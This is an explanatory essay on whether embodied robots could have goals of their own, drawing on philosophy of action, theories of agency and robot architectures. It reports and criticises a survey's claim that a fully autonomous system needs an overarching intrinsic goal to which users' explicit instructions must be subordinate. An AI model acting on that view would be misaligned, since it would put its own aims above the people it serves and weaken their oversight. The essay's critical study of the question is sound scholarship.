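# Do Embodied Agents Have Goals of Their Own? Robot Autonomy, Intrinsic Goals and Alignment

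## What it would mean for a robot to have goals of its own

An embodied agent is a system, usually a robot, that senses and acts through a body in a physical environment. Every working robot pursues some goal, such as reaching a room or lifting a cup, and usually an identifiable person or company set that goal. Philosophers, roboticists and AI researchers disagree about whether a robot could also have goals of its own, and about whether having a body makes any difference.

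The dispute matters for alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend, within acceptable limits. Assigned goals are those that a designer, trainer or user sets for a robot. If a robot with only assigned goals misbehaves, then someone set the wrong goal or failed to convey the right one, or the robot was not competent enough to achieve it. A robot with goals of its own could also misbehave because it put those goals first, even though it understood exactly what people asked for.

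A household delivery robot, for example, might have wheels, an arm, a tray and an off switch. It carries things from room to room on request and drives back to its dock when its battery runs low. The goal of running errands plainly comes from the household. It is less clear where the goal of recharging comes from, since nobody asks the robot to recharge each time.

### From having a body to having goals

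*Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) states unusually directly that embodied systems have goals of their own. The paper surveys what language models would need to match the breadth of human intelligence. It lists embodiment first and calls it the foundation for "intrinsic goal-directed behavior". It claims that an embodied system "necessarily has agency", meaning that the system performs actions it desires to perform, based on goals and needs, and has complete control over those actions. It adds that a fully autonomous system must have an overarching intrinsic goal, and that every other goal, including explicit instructions from users, must be subordinate to it.

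Laid out as a chain, the claim runs:

1. The robot has a body, through which it senses and changes its surroundings.
2. Having a body, it acts toward ends, and does so intentionally.
3. Acting toward ends with nobody directing each move, it is autonomous.
4. An autonomous system needs some goal that does not come from outside, so the robot has intrinsic goals.

This chain is a reconstruction. Mumuni and Mumuni don't number any steps, and they treat goal-directed behaviour as a requirement for autonomy, whereas in the chain it is a step that leads to autonomy.

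People who reject the conclusion object to different parts of the argument. Philosophers of action question step 2, asking what turns a movement into an intentional action. Those who think needs are the source of goals would amend step 1 to require a body with something to keep in balance, such as a temperature or a charge. Those who reserve goals for self-maintaining systems deny that step 4 follows from step 3, because they think a robot's autonomy is of the wrong kind. Others hold that goals arise through learning, in which case step 1 is unnecessary and a bodiless program might have goals too. Some philosophers hold that crediting a system with goals is only a way of describing it that predicts its behaviour. They can accept step 2 as that kind of description and deny that step 4 states any further fact.

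The survey supports the chain less than its wording suggests. "Necessarily has agency" is a description of embodied systems, while "must have an overarching goal" is a requirement for engineers to meet. If embodied systems necessarily had agency, engineers would have little need to add a goal. Yet Mumuni and Mumuni report that language models show limited awareness of goals by default, and they review ways to add it: writing high-level goals into the prompt, encoding them in a knowledge graph, fine-tuning on chosen data, and training on human feedback. In all of these methods, people assign the goals. Mumuni and Mumuni describe one group of methods as working "in a more intrinsic manner", but they mean only that engineers build the goal into the system's framework instead of typing it into a prompt.

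Desire causes a similar difficulty. Early in the survey, Mumuni and Mumuni distinguish general intelligence from "Strong AI" and assign desires and inner motivation to Strong AI, but their later definition of agency relies on desire. In their example, two machines help the victims of a traffic accident although nobody trained them to do so. The machines act on a higher goal that fits society's values, and somebody would have had to make sure that it did. The survey therefore states the claim clearly but provides weak evidence for it.

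### Five things "intrinsic" can mean

Much of the trouble comes from one adjective, which writers use for at least five different contrasts.

A robot's own goals can mean its *final* goals, which it pursues for their own sake, as opposed to its *instrumental* goals, which it pursues because they serve other goals. When the delivery robot opens the hall door to reach a parcel, opening the door is instrumental. Recharging is normally instrumental too, since the robot needs power to make deliveries. But suppose the engineers wrote a rule that sends the robot to its dock when its charge falls below 20 percent, whatever else it is doing. Docking then serves no further goal within the program, so it is a final goal. The engineers still assigned it, so a goal can be final without being the robot's own.

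It can also mean that the goal is *self-generated*, arising from the system's own operation or learning without anyone specifying it directly. This condition is fairly easy to meet. If someone asks for the parcel, the robot's planning software may produce the subgoal "look behind the coat rack", which no person chose. A more interesting case would be a robot that keeps learning in the home, begins waiting outside the study because many requests start there, and still waits there after the study's owner has moved out.

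Another question is whether a robot has a *stake* in an outcome, meaning that the outcome is good or bad for the robot itself and not only for its users. A late parcel is bad for the household, but it is unclear whether a flat battery is bad for the robot or only for the people waiting. The text a robot produces does little to settle this. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot in an office. During early development, the charging dock malfunctioned while the battery was running down, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote pages of text, including mock diagnoses such as "docking anxiety" and lyrics for a musical about failing to dock. Newer models did not respond this way. Human writing contains many robots in distress, so a model trained on it could produce such text whether or not it had a stake in the battery.

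In a fourth use, an intrinsic goal is one that belongs to the system and not just to an observer's description of it. Someone who watches the robot roll down the corridor will say that it is trying to get to the kitchen, which may be a fact about the robot or just a handy summary of its path. Froese (2007) argued in *On the Role of AI in the Ongoing Paradigm Shift* that the AI systems of his day had only the identity that researchers projected onto them. He pointed out that in some research the investigator even has to decide which part of the set-up counts as the agent. Current robots illustrate this worry. The language model that plans the delivery may run in a distant data centre, serve other bodies at the same time, and be replaced by a different model next month, so it isn't obvious which of these things would own the goal.

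Finally, machine-learning researchers use the term *intrinsic motivation* when a learning system is rewarded for something internal, such as the error in its predictions of what it will see, instead of for success at a task. A delivery robot with this kind of curiosity reward might spend its idle hours in the spare room because its predictions are worst there. Its designers still wrote the reward rule, and the technical term does not imply that the robot has anything at stake or has a goal that nobody assigned.

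Unless another sense is marked, an *intrinsic goal* means a self-generated goal in which the system has a stake. If no stake were required, every subgoal about coat racks would count, and the claim about embodied agents would be true but uninteresting. The goal must also be self-generated, because a goal could be good for the robot and still be chosen entirely by someone else.

### Two kinds of autonomy

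"Autonomous" is just as ambiguous. Roboticists usually mean operational autonomy, the ability to carry out tasks without human help. A delivery robot that crosses a cluttered house with no remote operator has a good deal of it. Philosophers more often mean the capacity to choose one's own goals. The robot's trip is no evidence of that capacity, because somebody requested it, and even a robot that never needed human intervention might not choose its own goals.

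Choosing goals may not be enough to make them a robot's own either. A robot that picked its errands with a random number generator would select its goals in a minimal sense, but they would not be its own in any meaningful sense. One proposal is that goals belong to a system when they arise from its continuing effort to keep its body stable. This gives embodiment a definite role, which the survey's chain does not.

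Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019) see a hazard in using the word "autonomy" for both people and machines. In technical practice the word describes a function, but in human life it is a normative term, tied to how people ought to be treated and what they are responsible for. Engineers who borrow human vocabulary for machines may end up attributing human values to them without having argued for it.

*Embodied cognition and circular causality* (Vernon, Lowe and colleagues, 2015) builds on work by Froese and others to place systems along two axes, behavioural autonomy and constitutive autonomy. Behavioural autonomy covers how far a system manages without human help and how far it sets its own goals. A system has constitutive autonomy if its own activity continually produces and maintains it. Living things have this property, and need it because they are easily damaged and run down without a steady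 supply of energy or matter. Systems that lack the required organisation have no constitutive autonomy and are placed in a separate region at the bottom of the paper's diagram.

The delivery robot belongs in that region however well it drives. It recharges its battery, but its activity does not build or rebuild its motors and frame. A bacterium would rank higher on the constitutive axis, even though it does no useful work for a household. For present purposes, one weakness of the scheme is that the behavioural axis combines independence from help with the setting of goals, which roboticists and philosophers distinguish. A robot can therefore move far along that axis just by needing less help.

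### Where a household robot's goals come from today

*HomeBody* (Gu et al., 2026) describes the common design for humanoid robots as a stack of three parts. A delivery robot can use the same design. The top part, a large model that handles language and images, uses the request and the camera views to choose the next step. The middle part carries out that step. It is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. The bottom part, a fast controller, keeps the body steady and the joints on course. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a roadmap from the group Grid Robotics, adds a monitor that runs alongside the stack and can stop or slow the body under preset safety rules without waiting for the top model.

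The two upper parts are each a *policy*, the standard term for a rule that gives, for every situation, the action to take or the probability of each possible action. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, write the arrangement down. Let I be the person's instruction, o what the robot has observed, l a short command in words, and a a movement. The planner is a policy π_plan(l | o, I): given the observations and the instruction, it yields a command. The controller is a policy π_move(a | o, l): given the observations and the command, it yields a movement. Averaging over the commands the planner might issue gives the policy of the whole robot (leaving out the treatment of memory):

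π(a | o, I) = ∫ π_move(a | o, l) π_plan(l | o, I) dl

For the delivery robot, the instruction *I* might be "bring me the parcel from the hall" and the command *l* might be "pick up the brown box". The robot follows each command until a stopping condition returns control to the planner. Hu and colleagues tried a fixed timer, a detector that checks whether the step has succeeded, and a time estimate from the planner itself. The detector did consistently well, and the planner's estimates did worst.

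The commands l in the formula are self-generated, because they arise inside the robot and nobody specified them. They are also instrumental, because they serve I, which is an input that no term in the formula produces.

Developers train vision-language-action models largely on recorded examples, including human-controlled robots and first-person video of people, so the models learn to imitate the demonstrator. For walking and balance, developers more often use reinforcement learning in simulation. A number called the *reward* scores the robot's behaviour, and training adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward usually plays no part after training. A robot that learns to walk well this way need not contain anything that represents the reward or aims at it.

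The robot in *Butter-Bench* shows how much of the remainder can be ordinary English. It is close to the delivery robot of the example: it has a tray, no arms, and a dock it can return to by itself. A standing prompt tells the model that it is a robot office manager and that it runs errands such as pick-ups and deliveries. Requests then arrive as chat messages, and one of them asks it to deliver the butter and head back to charge. The prompt also covers idle time. If there is nothing left to do, the robot should "put yourself in the best possible position to be of assistance". A visitor who saw it roll off unasked to a better waiting spot might well credit it with an aim of its own, and would be looking at a sentence that Sharrock and colleagues wrote. (The best model completed 40 percent of the tasks, against 95 percent for people steering the same robot. That was in October 2025, and the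 models are now several generations old.)

The design has been changing quickly, though people still supply the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, beat purpose-trained policies on many robot benchmarks without any training for the tasks, according to an early evaluation that *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites. Huh and colleagues dropped the vision-language-action layer and let Astra call a library of skills such as walking, grasping and opening drawers. Their humanoid tidied a kitchen it had not seen before. Google has kept the layered design. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a planner that passes motor execution to whichever vision-language-action model the developer connects and halts a humanoid when a person comes near. In a demonstration, the planner has a four-legged robot fetch a snack on spoken request. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada,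 2026) followed in November with a new vision-language-action model.

Requests to a home robot can leave a lot unspecified. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) treats homes as a representative setting for vision-language-action models, partly because requests there are ambiguous and the users are not experts. In one case, a person asked the HomeBody robot to fetch some forgotten medicine and throw out "the bad carton" along the way. The medicine was out of sight in a drawer, which the robot located from stored images. The person set both goals, and the robot had to work out the details needed to achieve them.

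Such goals have little persistence of their own. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes a robot that is reaching for a red cup when the user tells it to bring the blue one. The monitor interrupts the planner, the planner cancels the grasp, and the software confirms that the arm has stopped before sending any conflicting movement. The plan then no longer includes the red cup, so the robot keeps that goal only as long as the user's request for it stands. The example shows how the design should behave and is not a test result.

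The same roadmap describes increasing levels of work that people might hand over to a robot: single actions, whole tasks, workflows, and standing roles such as looking after breakfast. With a standing role, the person names an area of responsibility and the robot picks the tasks. It might find that the milk is low and go to get more, a goal that no one gave it. At higher levels, a larger share of the robot's goals will be self-generated. More responsibility does not by itself give the robot a stake in those goals, and whether it could ever have one is a separate question.

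## What makes a movement an intentional action

The delivery robot's arm rises when it lifts a parcel and when a child runs into it from below, but only the lifting looks like something the robot did. People know this difference from their own experience, where a wink is an action and an eyelid twitch isn't, even if the lid moves in exactly the same way. The argument that a robot with a body must have goals requires some of its movements to be intentional actions, and philosophers have disagreed since the 1950s about what makes a movement intentional.

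### Causes, guidance, reasons and plans

Donald Davidson gave what became the standard answer in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). A person acts intentionally when a desire and a belief together cause the movement. For example, a woman walks to the hall because she wants her parcel and believes it is there. The desire and belief must cause the movement because she could have both and still go only to answer the door. The parcel would then be a reason to go, but not the reason she went. Davidson added that an action is intentional only under some descriptions. Someone who flips a switch to light a room may also alert a prowler outside. The same finger movement does both, but the person alerts the prowler unintentionally.

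Davidson also raised the best-known problem for his own theory. In a later paper he imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would do it, and this thought unnerves him so badly that his hands go slack. His desire and belief gave him a reason to loosen his grip and also caused it to loosen, yet he did not drop the man intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. For an action to be intentional, the belief and desire have to cause the movement *in the right way*, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way was.

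Harry Frankfurt rejected causal theories of action. In "The Problem of Action" (1978), he argued that whether a movement is an action depends on how the agent is related to it while it is happening, not on what came before. A driver coasting downhill may touch neither brake nor wheel because the speed and direction suit him, but he is guiding the car as long as he is ready to correct it. The climber, however, has stopped guiding his fingers. Frankfurt's account also covers creatures that have few beliefs or none. A spider walking across the floor is moving its own legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls them, they may move the same way, but the spider is no longer moving them.

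It is hard to say when guidance belongs to the agent. A person's pupils widen as the light fades, and a mechanism inside the person keeps correcting their size, but nobody would say that the person is widening them. Frankfurt distinguished guidance by the agent from guidance by such a mechanism, but left the distinction largely unexplained. He also reserved "intentional action" for things done more or less deliberately, so on his view the spider acts, but not necessarily intentionally.

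In *Intention* (1957), G. E. M. Anscombe held that an action is intentional if one can ask the agent "why?" and expect a reason. An agent who answers "I didn't know I was doing that" rejects the question, but one who answers "no particular reason" accepts it. She added that agents know what they are doing without observing themselves. She gave the example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the man's basket differs from his own list, the mistake is in what he bought, but if it differs from the detective's list, the mistake is in what the detective wrote.

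Davidson objected that people can do something intentionally without knowing it. A man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies may not know whether the tenth is legible, but if it is, he made it intentionally. Anscombe herself thought that a cat stalking a bird has an intention, but a cat can't answer "why?", so the ability to answer can't be the only test.

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman focuses on intentions about the future and argues that to intend something is to have settled on it, which is more than wanting it. A woman may want to spend Friday in Rome and also want to spend it in Oslo, but once she intends to go to Rome, she stops deliberating, looks for a flight, and turns down a lunch in Oslo. People need such commitments because they don't have time to reconsider everything at every moment. Bratman's account fits unplanned action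 less well. Someone who catches a falling glass does so intentionally, but it is hard to identify a plan behind the catch.

Bratman's account is especially important for machines because he helped turn it into a software design in the 1980s. Pezzulo, Calvi and Castelfranchi call the resulting belief-desire-intention model the most famous agent architecture of its kind. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) describes how such a program can treat its chosen goals as intentions and persist with them instead of recalculating at every moment. The program can still switch when a higher-priority goal arises.

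### A definition that a bacterium satisfies

All this work centres on human beings, with the spider as a partial exception. Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* contrasts the philosophers' notion of agency, which rests on intention, with one from theorists of life and embodied cognition. She argues that only the second can show that systems other than individual humans are autonomous agents. The conditions for agency she draws on come from *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009), which criticised existing definitions for explaining "agent" through words such as "goal", "action" and "perception" that need just as much explaining.

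They proposed three conditions. *Individuality* means that the system itself, rather than an observer, defines the boundary between it and its surroundings. *Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is an active source of its interactions with its environment. *Normativity* means that it regulates this activity according to its own norms, which it can meet or fail to meet. Gas in a container fails the individuality condition because only the container holds it together. A kitten being warmed by its mother is an individual and benefits from the warmth, but it fails the asymmetry condition because the mother is the source of the warming. A person with a Parkinson's tremor is an individual and the source of the movement, but does not regulate the tremor according to any norm. A bacterium that swims toward food meets all three conditions.

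Asymmetry is harder to pin down than it sounds. A gliding bird uses almost none of its own energy, so energy can't be the criterion. Barandiaran and colleagues write the idea as three equations:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), with p in Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical. In the third, the system changes p, a part of Q, during some interval T, and no equation has the environment doing the same. For example, a diver standing on a cliff interacts with solid ground. With a few muscle movements the diver leaves the ground, and from then on gravity causes nearly all of the motion. A person who slipped would fall in almost the same way, but only the diver changed the conditions of the interaction.

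The full definition describes an organisation that would meet all three conditions. An agent is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if isolated. The network must also adjust how it interacts with its environment in ways that help keep some of those processes going. Its norms come from what it needs to continue. Barandiaran and colleagues don't restrict this definition to living things, and suggest that habits or patterns of brain activity could form such networks.

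This defines agency, a weaker notion than intentional action. A bacterium has no reasons, so it could not act intentionally in Davidson's sense. Mumuni and Mumuni conflate the two in their survey, explaining "agency" as the performing of intentional actions. A robot might have one without the other, so evidence for one doesn't establish both.

### Where the robot passes and where it fails

Applied to the delivery robot, a thermostat, a bacterium and a person, the five accounts give these verdicts:

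| Account and condition | Delivery robot | Thermostat | Bacterium | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson: a belief and a desire cause the movement in the right way | Yes, if states with the right causal role are enough; otherwise doubtful | No | No | Yes |
| Anscombe: the agent can say why, and knows without observation what it is doing | Can answer, but checks its movements by observation | No | No | Yes |
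| Frankfurt: the agent guides the movement | Something guides it; unclear whether that is the robot | No, only a mechanism makes corrections | Probably | Yes |
| Bratman: the agent commits to plans and acts on them | Yes in form | No | No | Yes |
| Barandiaran and colleagues: individuality, asymmetry and normativity | No | No | Yes | Yes, but not during a tremor |

The verdicts on the bacterium and the tremor come from Barandiaran and colleagues. The others are inferred from the conditions, some more confidently than others. The thermostat is the easiest case. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) find that it lacks even the undemanding kind of agency they look for in AI systems, because it has no model of the effects of its actions and can't adapt if those effects change.

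On Davidson's theory, whether the robot acts intentionally depends on what counts as a belief. When the robot fetches the parcel, one internal state represents the parcel as being in the hall, another carries the request, and together they cause the command "pick up the brown box". If any states that play these roles count as a belief and a desire, the robot has both. It would also have beliefs on Daniel Dennett's view, which is that a system has beliefs if ascribing them reliably predicts its behaviour. Davidson himself required more, because he thought that only a creature with language and a grasp of the difference between true and false belief could believe anything. Little argument was once needed to show that no machine met this requirement. The case is less clear now that the planner is a language model, although one can still doubt that the model grasps anything.

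Deviant causal chains are less of a problem for the robot than for the climber. Suppose that a request to put down a vase sets off so much computation that the power dips, the gripper opens, and the vase drops neatly onto the table. The request caused the result, but the robot did not put the vase down. An engineer can say exactly what went wrong: the command never passed through the controller that moves the arm. Nobody can yet specify in this way the causal path that a human being's intentional action must take.

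Anscombe's test gives a mixed result. When asked why it is opening a drawer, the robot can reply that the medicine is inside. That reply may well be correct, but a language model could produce an equally fluent one whatever had moved the arm. Like the shopper in Anscombe's example, the planner has its own command available without looking. But it needs cameras and a success detector to find out whether the gripper closed on the box, as the detective has to watch the shopper to record what he buys.

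The robot does best on guidance, but guidance also makes it hardest to say what counts as the robot. If the box slips, the controller tightens the grip, and if someone blocks the corridor, the planner finds another way. Frankfurt had such corrections in mind. But the planner may be running in a data centre, and then one could compare it to the boy with the strings. The robot resembles the walking spider if the planner counts as part of it, and the spider whose legs the boy pulls if it doesn't. The movements alone don't settle which description is right.

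The robot meets Bratman's condition in form because engineers designed it to. It holds to a command until a stopping condition returns control to the planner, and it stops pursuing the red cup when the user asks for the blue one, much as a sensible person gives up a plan that no longer serves a purpose. But Bratman thought creatures need to plan because they have many wants and little time, and the robot may lack that need.

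Only the last row gives an unqualified no. Barandiaran and colleagues observe that people usually call a robot an agent because its frame holds the parts together as one moving thing and because the whole performs in a way that an observer finds useful. Neither reason gives the robot a boundary or a norm of its own. They cite the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that an artifact's identity comes from the people who recognise it. Even the rule that sends the robot to its dock at 20 percent charge does not give it a norm of its own, because they treat a subsystem that regulates by a fixed norm, whatever the state of the whole, as an external constraint on the system.

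Four of the five accounts are therefore compatible with the claim that the robot acts intentionally, or at least that it acts. But those four don't address where an agent's ends come from. The robot clearly fails the fifth account, which ties action to the agent's own norms.

### Desired, and under complete control

The survey's definition requires an intentional action to be both desired and under complete control. Taken literally, the requirement of complete control rules out everyone. A person carrying a tray can trip, and her grip depends on reflexes that she can't inspect. The gliding bird relies mostly on the wind. Skilled action is a further problem for the definition, since a practised typist does not attend to each finger. *On Automaticity and Control* presents this as a puzzle, because action expresses the agent's control and yet people also do things automatically.

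One could repair the condition by requiring enough control instead of complete control, which is roughly what Frankfurt did. A household robot can meet this weaker condition, but so can a robot that only carries out orders, so meeting it doesn't support the idea that the robot has goals of its own. "Complete control" might instead mean control over whether to act at all. The household robot does badly by that standard, because a safety monitor can halt its body without input from the planner. People also fail it, though less often. A security guard can stop a visitor in mid-stride, even though the visitor was walking intentionally.

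Desire fails for another reason. Suppose an employee in a post room carries a parcel to the third floor because her manager asked her to. She has no interest in the parcel or the person who ordered it, but she wants to do what her manager asked and believes this is how to do it. She can explain why she is in the lift, she steers round a trolley, and she keeps to her errand when a colleague suggests coffee. She meets all four philosophers' conditions while acting on a goal that came from someone else. So intentional action does not require a self-generated goal, and a robot could act intentionally on every errand without having an intrinsic goal.

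### Adopting a goal and having one's own

A defender of the survey could reply that the employee does have goals of her own, since she took on the errand because she wants her wages or the manager's good opinion. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995), distinguished executive autonomy from motivational autonomy. An agent with executive autonomy decides how to reach a goal, while one with motivational autonomy has its own goals and takes on other agents' goals only when doing so serves its own. He also treated autonomy as relational, meaning that an agent is autonomous from a particular agent and for a particular goal. The delivery robot, for example, can be autonomous from the household in choosing its route but not in choosing whether to go.

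Castelfranchi later defined adoption precisely in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011). Agent x adopts the goal p from agent y if x has the goal p because x believes that y has it, and only while x believes this. The employee fits the definition, since she would turn back if she learned that the manager no longer wanted the parcel delivered. The robot's outward behaviour fits it too. But Castelfranchi contrasts adopted goals with goals that are designed into a system or imposed on it from outside, where the system has no real choice. An agent that adopts an order could violate it, and needs some motive for following it.

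The robot might violate an order, for example by refusing to carry boiling water past a toddler, but engineers wrote the safety rule behind that refusal. They also trained the model to be helpful when no rule applies. If that helpfulness counts as a motive, the robot adopts the household's goals; otherwise, the household imposes them. Castelfranchi's scheme doesn't settle which, partly because he classes both engineered motives and evolved drives, such as the employee's need for food, as goals that an agent is given.

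The theory appears to support the survey's requirement of an overarching goal. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) summarises the principle that an agent adopts a goal only if it believes the goal serves goals it already has. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe argue in *Autonomy* that if every goal came from another agent, the chain of adoption would never end. They conclude that some agents must generate goals from *motivations*, which are standing preferences that derive from nothing further. Greed is a motivation in this sense, and robbing a bank is a goal it might produce.

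This is a good argument that adoption has to stop somewhere, but it doesn't show that adoption stops in the robot. The chain from the parcel request can end with the person who wanted the parcel. Even if the robot needs some motive for complying, a designer can assign it a final goal such as "carry out the household's requests". Castelfranchi himself allows that adoption is occasionally altruistic, with no private advantage. The employee's hunger differs from the robot's final goal because nobody specified her hunger and going hungry is bad for her. Both features are marks of an intrinsic goal, but the regress argument requires neither.

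### Popa's case that the goals remain human

Popa (2021), in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, goes further and argues that an AI system's goals belong to people. She grants that such systems can work out how to reach a goal and even set goals for themselves, but these are sub-goals that help to achieve what the designers wanted. Animals have survival and reproduction as goals whether or not they can represent them, whereas an AI system exists to solve somebody's problem. She extends this to artificial organisms that could reproduce. If scientists gave them that ability because it was cheaper than building each generation from scratch, the research project would still explain why the offspring exist.

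Popa therefore allows AI systems a minimal kind of agency but holds that "the goal does not belong to the AI itself". She adapts this notion of minimal agency from Barandiaran and colleagues. Their preliminary description asks only that a system act according to some goal or norm, and Popa counts the designers' norm as enough. But their final condition requires the system to generate or sustain the norm from within, or at least to internalise it. By that standard, a robot that runs entirely on its designers' norms has no minimal agency.

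Popa is worried about responsibility. In one of her cases, a toy robot that has learned to run around the flat to entertain a child collides with the child and injures it. Some philosophers see a "responsibility gap" here, since nobody programmed the robot to run. Popa answers that the robot went wrong by the standard set by its designers' purpose and ordinary norms such as safety, and that we can use this standard to trace responsibility to the people and institutions that should have tested it.

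The reply is that Popa moves too quickly from why a thing exists to what goals it has. Parents may have a child to keep the farm in the family. That explains why the child exists, but it doesn't make farming the child's goal or make everything the child later wants a sub-goal of the parents' goal. Popa's reproducing organisms look similar. The scientists' budget explains why the organisms can reproduce, but if the organisms maintained themselves as a bacterium does, Barandiaran and colleagues would credit them with norms of their own, whatever the scientists intended.

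Learned behaviour also makes the word "sub-goal" harder to defend. A robot that still waits outside the study after its owner has moved out is no longer serving anyone. Popa can call this a malfunction, and by the designers' standard it is one, but that standard does not explain what produces the behaviour. Fred Dretske, among others, thought that learning could give a system reasons of its own.

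Popa's verdict still holds for the current delivery robot, despite the reply. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that a norm can start outside an individual, as social norms do, provided that the individual internalises it and is affected by success or failure. An employee who keeps losing parcels may be fired or lose her self-respect. A late parcel has no comparable effect on the robot, though its makers may retrain the model. The argument about responsibility doesn't depend on whether Popa is right. An owner is still answerable when their dog bites someone, even though a dog has goals of its own if anything does.

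## The view that a body with needs supplies its own goals

The delivery robot stops working if its battery runs out, but not if a parcel is late. Some researchers think this difference shows how a robot could come to have goals of its own. Every physical agent uses energy, heats up and wears out, so it has to maintain itself whatever job people give it. If the household sold the robot to a hotel, all its errands would change, but it would still need to recharge.

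The strongest case for this view starts from the claim that nobody assigned the robot its need for energy. An engineer chose the battery, but nobody chose the physics by which driving drains it. The need also seems to determine what is good or bad for the robot itself, because a robot that runs flat, overheats or snaps an axle can no longer do anything. If the robot uses that need to guide its behaviour, it has an intrinsic goal, because the goal comes from its own situation and the robot has a stake in it. On this view, a body matters only because it runs down, so a chess program, which never has to find its own electricity, has no such goal.

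### A robot that eats in order to mine

The best-known illustration of this idea comes from the Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda's "The Design of a Fungus-Eater" (1962). Toda imagined a robot that collects uranium ore alone on a distant planet. With nobody to refuel it, the robot lives on wild fungus, and it may have to pass up some ore to get it.

To study how people plan, Toda turned the story into a series of games simple enough to solve exactly. *The Theory and an Experiment on a Simple Fungus-Eater Game* (Toda and Miyamae, 1967) describes one in which the robot comes to a fork after every stretch of road. With probability *p*, one path has a fungus and the other has a piece of ore. Otherwise both paths are empty. Each stretch uses one unit of fungus, and a fungus provides enough energy for *a* stretches.

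The solution depends on the product *pa*. If the robot takes the fungus, it gives up one piece of ore but can keep going for *a* more stretches, on which it can expect to come across *pa* pieces. Suppose a fungus lasts for three stretches. If the pair turns up at half the forks, the robot can expect 1.5 pieces for the one it gives up, so it should eat until it has enough to last out its working life and then only mine. If the pair turns up at only a quarter of the forks, it can expect 0.75 pieces. The best policy is then never to eat, and the robot starves when its first supply runs out.

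Toda and Miyamae accept this consequence. They explain that the fungus has value only as a means and that staying alive is not part of the robot's goal. A robot that gorges on fungus may look as if it is trying to survive, but it eats only because eating helps it collect more ore. The fungus eater therefore has one final goal, which somebody assigned to it. Unlike a cow, which eats without having a mission, the robot would have no reason to eat if its makers cancelled the mission.

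The example therefore supports less than later admirers have sometimes claimed. It does show that an agent with a body can't value things by its mission alone. Nakahara and Toda (1964), in *Optimal Strategies and Human Behavior in Fungus-Eater Game 4*, studied a more complicated game in which ore and fungus turn up independently and the robot's life has a fixed length. They found that the right choice between the same fungus and the same ore depends on how much fungus the robot has in store, even though only ore counts toward its score.

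### Self-sufficient robots

Rolf Pfeifer, a roboticist in Zurich, used Toda's creature as a model for real machines, and Pfeifer (1994) called his experimental robots the "New Fungus Eaters". His textbook with Christian Scheier, *Understanding Intelligence* (1999), develops the idea in a chapter called *Embodied Cognitive Science*. Pfeifer and Scheier recommend studying "complete agents", which can function in the real world without a human intermediary. A complete agent has a body, learns about its surroundings only through its own sensors, adapts to change, and is self-sufficient.

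They define self-sufficiency as the ability to avoid irrecoverable deficits. Running out of energy is one such deficit, and falling too far behind with work is another. Their example is a robot that collects drink cans. If it stays at the charging station too long, more cans pile up than it could clear in all its remaining time. Suppose the delivery robot gets four requests an hour and can handle ten an hour when it is off the dock. It keeps up as long as it spends less than 60 percent of its time charging. If it charges for longer, the backlog grows every day.

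This definition gives upkeep and work equal weight, which Toda's did not. It describes a balance that an observer can check, but leaves open whether the robot aims at that balance. Pfeifer and Scheier make this distinction when they write that animals don't have tasks, because a "task" is an observer's summary of what certain behaviour achieves, and nothing inside the animal need represent it.

David McFarland, a biologist who studied animal behaviour and later worked with roboticists, separated two abilities that self-sufficient animals combine. An agent has energy autonomy if it can obtain its own energy. It has motivational autonomy if its own internal state, such as its hunger, determines what it does next. (Castelfranchi used the same phrase for something more demanding.)

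Few robots have had much energy autonomy. Kelly, Holland and colleagues, including McFarland, wrote in *Artificial Autonomy in the Natural World* (1999) that nearly all mobile robots of the time depended on people for energy, information or both, while even the simplest animals provide for themselves. The team set out to build a robot predator that would also provide for itself. In *Energetically autonomous robots*, Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues describe EcoBot-II, a robot designed to run entirely on insects. Microbes in its fuel cells break down dead flies and produce electricity. The delivery robot lacks this independence because it draws its power from a socket that the household pays for. But it does decide when to dock, whereas a robot could get its energy from flies without deciding anything.

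According to Pfeifer and Scheier, one agent can control another completely if it knows the other's internal state and the laws by which that state changes. The less it knows, the more autonomy the other has in relation to it. A person can't always get a horse to drink, for example, partly because the person can't see how thirsty it is. Pfeifer and Scheier conclude that learning makes a robot more autonomous, because it gives the robot a history that its designers don't fully know. This account is useful for understanding control but less convincing about whose goals a robot pursues. A printer that jams for reasons nobody can work out is hard to control, but no one thinks it has goals of its own.

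Needs are not goals either. A car needs oil without aiming at it. *Guilty Robots* (2009), a review of McFarland's book *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs*, explains that he distinguished several ways a system can be related to a goal. A goal-achieving system changes what it does once it has reached the goal, for instance by stopping. A goal-seeking system tends toward a goal without representing it internally. McFarland reserved "goal-directed" for systems whose behaviour is guided by a representation of the goal. A body that merely runs down needn't be any of these. The delivery robot is at least goal-achieving, because it leaves its dock when the battery is full, and it is probably goal-directed too, because its software stores a target charge.

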